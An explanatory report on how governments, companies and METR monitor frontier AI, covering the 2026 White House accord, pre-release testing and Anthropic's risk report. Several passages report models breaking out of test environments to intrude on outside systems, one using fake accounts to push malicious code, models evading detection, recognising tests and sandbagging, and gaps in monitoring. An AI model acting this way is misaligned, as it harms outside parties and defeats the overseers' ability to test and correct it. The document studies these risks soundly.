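# International monitoring of frontier AI by governments and companies: what it can and cannot do

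## What frontier AI is and what it means to monitor it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that developers build on them. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. In international monitoring, governments and companies try to track together how developers build and use these systems, so that they can notice dangerous developments in time to stop them. Nearly all existing arrangements date from 2023 or later, and most are voluntary.

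No technical threshold marks where the frontier begins. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union adopted that November, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a mostly Chinese team with a co-lead from Cambridge, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for size or training effort. Such definitions keep up with the technology, but the models they cover change over time. A model that counted as frontier two years ago no longer does, though it is as capable as it was then and thousands of people may have copies.

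*Superintelligence*, one word, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It differs from *super intelligence*, two words, which is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. An executive order introduced the official term across federal agencies in September 2026, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

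### From chips to release

Frontier models are trained on specialised chips that do many calculations at once. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Developers, or cloud companies that rent to them, install the chips in data centres. The computing work the chips do is called *compute* and is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition.

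The model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a *weight*. Training sets the weights. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and when the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error slightly smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model.

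A second stage, post-training, refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. It takes less compute and more human labour. The same experts found that recent gains in capability had come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models work longer on each answer, rather than from making models larger. A developer can also train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation, which some researchers have done with as few as 1,000 examples. Monitoring that looks for enormous training runs could therefore miss dangerous models that gained their capabilities in these ways.

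The developer's own staff are normally the first to use a model, which is later released as either a closed model or an *open-weight model*. Customers use a closed model over the internet while the weights stay on servers that the company controls, so the company can look for abuse and change or withdraw the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Nobody can recall it after that, and users can remove its safeguards and run it without a company monitoring its use.

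An outsider has something different to look at in each stage:

| Stage | What an outsider could observe | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Chip making and sale | Output of a few factories, shipments, export records | Chips that smugglers divert on the way |
| Data centre | Buildings, power use, number of chips | What the chips compute |
| Training | A developer's advance notice, a cloud company's customer records | Data, methods, the abilities that emerge |
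| Finished model before release | Results of outside tests, if the developer grants access | Whatever the tests fail to bring out |
| Internal use | What the company reports or an employee discloses | Nearly everything else |
| Release | Behaviour of the public version; for an open-weight model, the weights too | What people do with private copies |

Hardware is the easiest part to see, because it is bulky and countable and few organisations hold it. Internal use is probably the hardest. Policymakers and the public know especially little about systems that companies run only for themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and these systems can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's testing of unreleased models led to a breach of internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts mentioned the breach in a discussion summarised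 in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Even when outsiders run it, good results before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* when a model shows signs of knowing that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the evaluator learns little about how it behaves in real use.

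### Who builds and who watches

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. The best-known Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all of which have released models with open weights. Most of the hardware is in these two countries. Tanner and colleagues report that a UN scientific panel put the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

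Governments monitor frontier AI in different ways. The US government works mostly through agreements with companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The 2026 agreements cover testing before release. The UK has a comparable body, the AI Security Institute. The European Commission applies a binding law, the AI Act, under which its AI Office supervises the largest models. In China, a national standards committee issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. China also has research institutes in the field, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose Zeng Yi co-led the World Internet Conference study.

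### The harms, and the doubts about international rules

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, gave the three usual reasons for concern about frontier AI at a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

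Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The evidence for this risk is the firmest. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

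*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that systems lacked the abilities for it, but its evidence ends in late 2025 and models have become much more capable since. Bengio told the Security Council meeting that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Such behaviour falls short of loss of control, but it is the kind of early sign a monitor would want to know about. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference team still found the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "insufficiently understood".

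Concentration of power means that a few companies or governments gain so much economic, military or political strength through AI that nobody else can restrain them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named misuse and loss of control as the two major risks at the same meeting and, by Xinhua's account, left this one out. Rules that limit who may build the most capable models reduce the number of places where misuse or loss of control can begin, but they also concentrate power in the builders who remain. That month, Pakistan's government backed calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*.

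Others doubt that the harms justify international rules at all. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that Washington would not accept, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the same speech, he promised to watch the technology closely, so he objects to outside control more than to watching. MacCarthy and Schonander's concern is more practical. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), they argue that US–China talks should stay a modest exchange of technical practice and not resemble an arms-control negotiation, and they point to a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled.

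Rules that come early may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. Monitoring has some appeal both to those who want rules early and to those who would rather wait, because it gathers evidence without yet forbidding anything.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a restaurant has to keep its fridge below a certain temperature. Each morning the cook reads the dial and writes the temperature in a log. This is *monitoring*, which means gathering information. An inspector then checks the log against her own thermometer. This is *verification*, which means checking whether what someone says about their conduct is true. If the fridge is too warm and the city fines the owner or shuts the kitchen, that is *enforcement*. Any of these can be missing. If nobody checks the log, its entries may be accurate or made up, and an inspector who has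 no power to fine the owner can only object to what she finds.

Much of what the world knows about frontier AI comes from the developers' own logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks self-reporting does not replace outside checks and lists four ways to do better: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms built into chips, and legal protection for employees who speak up. It thinks it is possible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a developer uses and roughly where, what data went into training, and whether the developer followed its own testing rules. But the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince another party. It is therefore easier for an inspector to establish how many chips a developer ran than what the resulting model would do.

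Two terms used here come from arms control. *National technical means* are a state's own ways of observing another state without its consent, such as satellites. *Managed access* is a set of inspection rules that let inspectors confirm a fact without seeing secrets.

Monitors also have to agree on what to report. An *incident* is, broadly, an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, but definitions differ. The World Internet Conference definition covers only events with actual consequences, such as injury, property loss or disruption to infrastructure, so it excludes cases where someone stops an agent just before it does harm. Bengio has asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Of the 24 countries that the conference's team assessed from public information, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing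 near misses.

### From Bletchley to autumn 2026

The United States and China both took part in the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where governments promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but had no means of checking one another. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and the last two dropped "safety" from their titles, becoming the "AI Action Summit" and the "AI Impact Summit". By then Washington would accept little beyond voluntary coordination, according to an opinion article in Arab News, *Global AI governance at a crossroads*. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Outside the summits, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according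 to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In July all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither the United States nor China joined them, which The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) treats as the main doubt about the initiative. A week later Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary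 accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Four questions for any arrangement

One can ask the same four questions about arrangements as different as a pledge, a treaty and a chip tracker: who sees what, who checks it, what happens after a breach, and who does not take part. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, illustrates how these questions apply. Tanner and colleagues describe its terms.

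Under the order, developers who choose to take part give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The process for deciding which models qualify is classified.

The order is less clear about who checks the model. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead, while NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consultative role. The order does not directly mention testing. Officials may therefore have a model for a month, and their only stated task would be to decide whether it belongs on the list.

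The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, so a developer that declines to take part has no permit to lose. Any American company can stay out, and Chinese developers very likely will, because they have little reason to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

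## The White House Accord: companies monitoring themselves under a voluntary pledge

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 leaves nearly all the monitoring of frontier AI to the companies that build it. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Trump called it "morally binding". It adds no regulatory requirements, as Mascellino points out, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule.

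### The four commitments

The document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a detailed account of its wording. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well their behaviour matches its intentions (their *alignment*), both in training and in deployment. It watches for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats in particular, and makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
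2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

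Large companies oversee their accounts in much the same way. Staff keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again, and a board committee reads the reports.

Mascellino links the wording about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents all happened before release. The accord's controls apply from training onwards, which is earlier than the government sees a model under Executive Order 14409. It is less clear whether "deployment" includes a company's private use of its own models, the use outsiders know least about.

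However, the auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intends. A restaurant owner who thinks 12°C is cold enough for a fridge would pass such an audit, as long as the thermometer works and the cook records 12°C every morning.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. Meetings between rivals raise antitrust questions, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) puts to its contributors. The companies wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps," and that they would carry them out whether or not the law required it.

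### Who wrote it and who stayed out

The idea came from one of the companies. Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He pitched the accord at the dinner, which was for China's president, Xi Jinping, and later drafted it, according to press reports cited in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He called the result "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" (*Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, The Hitavada, 2026). The text had to suit both Amodei, who wants development to slow down, and Huang, who sees no conflict between innovation and safety, which probably explains why it is so general.

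Even so, two of the largest firms at the meeting, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. Their reasons are unclear, but Microsoft is unlikely to have found the accord too strict if its views in September were similar to those it published in December. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes well beyond anything in the accord. Microsoft also remains subject to outside scrutiny because its testing agreement with CAISI still applies.

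All six signatories are American. No Chinese developer takes part, and no foreign government has a role, although people all over the world use the signatories' models.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its dates

On the day of the signing, Trump said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs.

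The Force can call the companies to a meeting and publish what they agree to, as it did in December. It has no known power to demand documents, enter a laboratory or fine anyone. Some of its members have such powers, or something close to them, in their other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Bessent's Treasury helps run the pre-release access scheme under Executive Order 14409. Nobody has said whether they would use that authority against a company that fell behind on the accord.

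The accord itself had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the Force had met the companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | What it could still put off |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Deciding what the team may stop or delay |
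| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Agreeing on a standard with the other companies |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its commitments | The meeting, since the company only has to try |

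These dates make the pledge easier to check. By New Year's Day a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But most of the steps are preparations, and a company could meet every deadline without changing how it trains or tests a model.

### What the accord leaves open

Auditors can judge only what a company lets them see, and the accord sets no minimum level of access. To find out whether controls on hacking work, an auditor might want the unreleased model, records of what it did during training, and private conversations with the staff who run the tests. A company could provide all of that or just a few prepared documents, and either way it would have hired an external auditor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw unpublished material for its October 2026 review of Anthropic, but Anthropic had chosen to share it.

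There is also no common standard to audit against. A financial auditor applies accounting rules that the client did not write. The AI companies' auditors will begin with each company's own standards, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. That order could help if the auditors get a say in drafting the standards. Otherwise, two companies with very different ideas of acceptable risk could both pass. The regular meetings may eventually produce a shared standard, but nobody has set a date for one.

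The auditors have no deadline either. This matters more for AI than for financial accounts, because a company may have replaced a model by the time a slow audit of its controls is done.

Under the accord, the reports go only to the board committee. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but reports that people never see seem unlikely to do that. A short public statement from each auditor, saying what it had access to and whether it found serious failures, would give the public some confidence and need not reveal trade secrets.

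If the auditor finds a failure, the committee has to make sure the company fixes it. The accord has no further step if the committee does nothing, and no auditor can hold back a release. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch offenders. Duball observes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that can act against a company for deceiving the public about what it does.

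A board committee could still make a difference. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the company had ignored those concerns. A committee with a direct line to the staff who run the controls might have heard about them in time. Whether it would then have delayed a product depends on the directors, whom the company appoints.

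### What became of earlier pledges

The Biden administration had tried much the same thing. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, followed that September (White House, 2023), and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect model weights from theft.

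Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using a detailed rubric that gave points for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those zeros may be unfair, since a company that guards its weights well has reasons not to describe how. But outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that only the company can check, and most of the promises in the 2026 accord are of that kind.

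The pledge made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was easier to check. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a policy on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining at what point a risk would become intolerable and what the company would do then. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, so 8 of the 20 had missed the deadline. The 12 included all six signatories of the White House accord, as well as Microsoft and Amazon. METR's count doesn't cover whether companies follow their policies.

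The two records are not conclusive, but together they suggest that the six companies will probably meet the December deadlines, which call for steps outsiders can see. They also suggest that the companies will vary much more in how well they carry out the controls themselves.

### Is self-regulation enough?

Speed is the best argument for a voluntary standard. The accord went from an idea at a dinner to a signed text in about a week. Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force. But the accord was quick partly because it put off the difficult questions. Agreeing on the first dates took another nine weeks, and there is still no date for finishing an audit.

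A voluntary standard is also easy to change. If models develop a new dangerous ability in March, six companies can agree on a new test in April, while a law's thresholds may be out of date before it takes effect. But the companies can drop a test just as easily, and they have the most reason to when a competitor is about to overtake them.

The government also lacks expertise. Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He has a point, since the people who understand a frontier model best are usually those who built it. Government testers are short of money too. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the centre-left think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. But Congress could raise that budget, so the government's shortage of expertise is at least partly a choice.

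The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, gave the framework a mixed review. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In August he had been harsher about a separate White House framework for testing models, which was voluntary and unpublished. That framework would not reassure anyone, according to a Cato Institute notice, *Cato's Londoño*. Even a critic of regulation may therefore want the public to see what the companies and the government have agreed.

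Those who want binding rules object first that companies set the terms. The accord leaves companies free to define "the scope and scale of their own oversight", according to the summary of *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, Brookings Institution, 2026). Defenders can answer that an outside auditor and independent directors are a real limit on management, and that Zuckerberg never claimed the accord was the last word. But the company picks the auditor, pays it and writes the standard it applies, so Wheeler's objection seems to me to hold until someone else does at least one of these.

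Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. Duball reports that the companies already face lawsuits. OpenAI is defending a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The threat of damages may do more than the accord to make a board read its auditor's reports. But Anthropic also told investors that it was unclear which laws apply, and a court can award damages only after the harm has happened.

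Third Way grants that most developers cooperate with CAISI's voluntary testing, but calls this "not a durable solution" and wants a mandatory review that can keep a model off the market. Such a review needs capable reviewers, and Third Way describes CAISI as understaffed. A legal duty to pass a test that nobody has the staff to run would either hold up every release or become a formality. Third Way's answer is to fund CAISI properly, which it considers necessary even if independent verification organisations do the reviewing.

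Some of the companies want binding rules too. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, and Microsoft wants testing to be "mandatory under the rule of law". Sceptics may suspect large companies of favouring rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. That is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but a weak reason to keep the rules voluntary, since the head of another large company, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the voluntary ones.

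## Outside testing of models and the METR review of Anthropic

Outsiders were testing frontier models well before the White House accord directed companies to hire auditors. Some work for government institutes, which mostly measure what a model can do, and others work for METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's own account of its risks. In both cases, the company decides how much the testers see and is not obliged to hold back a model because of a bad result.

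### How a government institute tests a model

A test usually begins with a voluntary agreement. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Its current agreements let it keep testing a model after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

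Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version might refuse to write attack code, and a tester who sees only the refusal learns nothing about whether the model could have written it. Criminals sometimes find ways around refusals, so the underlying ability matters. Other kinds of access answer other questions:

| What the tester gets | What it makes possible | What stays uncertain |
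|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | Setting tasks and counting successes | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| A version without safeguards | Seeing what a determined misuser could get from the model | How well the safeguards on the public version work |
| The model's written reasoning | Looking for deception, or for signs that the model suspects a test | Anything the model does not write down |
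| The weights | Retraining the model and studying its inner workings | How the company itself uses the model |
| Internal records and staff | Comparing the company's claims with its conduct | Whatever the company leaves out |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had several of these kinds of access at once. In 2025 OpenAI gave it models without certain safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the automated monitors that look for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Developers of closed models have good reason not to share the weights, because they could be stolen. Theft isn't a concern with open-weight models, whose weights are already public, and outsiders can test them without an agreement. CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 by downloading them.

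NIST's announcement mentions no minimum time for a test, and Executive Order 14409 sets only a maximum of 30 days. Testers need time mainly because a model's first attempts understate its abilities. They have to find the instructions and tools that bring out its best work, and if they are rushed, they may report that the model can't do something it could do with better ones.

The subjects of outside tests have stayed fairly stable. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and checked how well its safeguards worked. The American institute, since renamed CAISI, now concentrates on national security.

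The results go to the developer first. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. NIST calls such changes "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no power to demand them. The public often learns little about the results. In May, NIST gave the number of evaluations but did not name the models.

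AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, and the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

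AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer connects models to the internet by default. This makes its tests safer but less like the conditions in which agents work. If Mythos 5 had been offline, the institute might have recorded how well it hacks but missed how far it goes to reach a goal.

### Do different institutes get the same answer?

If one government is to rely on another's tests, both need to get similar results from the same model. The international network of AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, has run joint exercises to test whether its members' results match. China is not a member of the network, whose founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

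In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to answer from a given text. In the larger second exercise, in early 2025, members put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers.

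The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. The variation in the grader is the bigger problem for anyone hoping to share results. If one institute uses human graders and another uses a model, and they report different rates of harmful answers in Telugu, the difference may come from the graders, the translation or the model under test. Readers cannot tell which from the rates alone.

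In a third exercise, later in 2025, the institutes moved on to testing agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so they paid more attention to their methods than to the scores. The three exercises have not produced a margin of error that one government could apply to another's findings, but they have shown that the institutes can work together on models that are easy to obtain. They did not test whether the institutes would share results on an unreleased model from one member's leading company, which is a harder question.

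### Why a test can show a danger but not its absence

If a model breaks into a well-defended computer even once, testers know it is able to. If it fails, they can't be sure that it lacks the ability, because they may have given it poor tools or stopped too soon. The model may also have held back on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Before the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks through the ordinary interface to find out quickly what it could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried before. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue. But the tasks were too easy to reveal the upper limit of its abilities, and METR said it would need more hard ones to find it. Based on the test, trends from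 earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Tendencies are harder to rule out than abilities, because a model may do something only rarely. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. If AISI had seen no misbehaviour in its 43 runs, the true rate could still have been about 7%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the institute would have needed about three million runs without misbehaviour.

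In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into outsiders' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Serious misbehaviour can be rare enough that no ordinary test would find it. Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find things it has missed, even before the reviewer has read anything.

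The arithmetic also holds only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If the model can tell the two apart, three million clean test runs may be very weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

### What Anthropic claimed and what METR was shown

Tests alone cannot rule out danger, so Anthropic combines them with other evidence in a written argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. One section deals with *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings at "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The assessment centres on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model the company calls Model 2.

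Anthropic argues first that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harmful things in secret. It also expects the misalignment it already knows about to do little harm, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It bases this last judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments with training meant to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It makes a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Finally, it expects monitoring and other safeguards to catch much of what remains. But if a model did have hidden misalignment throughout its behaviour, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

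An argument like this can still hold if one layer fails. Weak monitoring matters less if models cannot act in secret, and models' abilities matter less if their aims are good. But the layers also depend on one another. A model that recognised when it was being tested could make both its abilities and its aims look less dangerous than they are.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight" and ran no new tests for it. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after the company commented, but not its conclusions.

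### Why METR agreed, and why it was not reassured

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. This makes the rating less reassuring than it sounds, because a model's inability to cause a catastrophe doesn't show that it would behave safely if it were able to. Each new generation of models is a little more capable, so the rating is little evidence about the risk from the next one.

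In June, METR's tasks had failed to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, yet by October its agreement with Anthropic depended on those abilities being limited. The two positions are in tension but compatible, because METR could use trends and the model's visible mistakes to estimate what it had been unable to measure. But the estimate depends on expert judgement, and someone who trusted that judgement less would have little other evidence to rely on.

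Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Finding no higher risk is reassuring only if the methods used would have detected one, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Gaps were also evident in the public version. An automated monitor checked roughly half of the text that Anthropic's agents handled, and a second stage selected about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. Anthropic left the details of some weaknesses out of the public version, partly to keep them out of the training data of future models. This is sensible, but it gives the public too favourable an impression. Correcting that impression without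 publishing the details was probably the most useful thing METR's review did.

In earlier reviews, METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but doubted the arguments for them. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. Two months later, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, though other evidence did. After that review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. This suggests that criticism can change what Anthropic writes, but there is less evidence that it changes which models Anthropic builds or uses.

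This record could be a sign of independence, since METR criticises a company that controls its access and could have blocked the October review. A sceptic would point out that METR has endorsed the conclusion every time. The facts so far fit both readings, and a better test will be a case where METR thinks the risk is high and the company disagrees.

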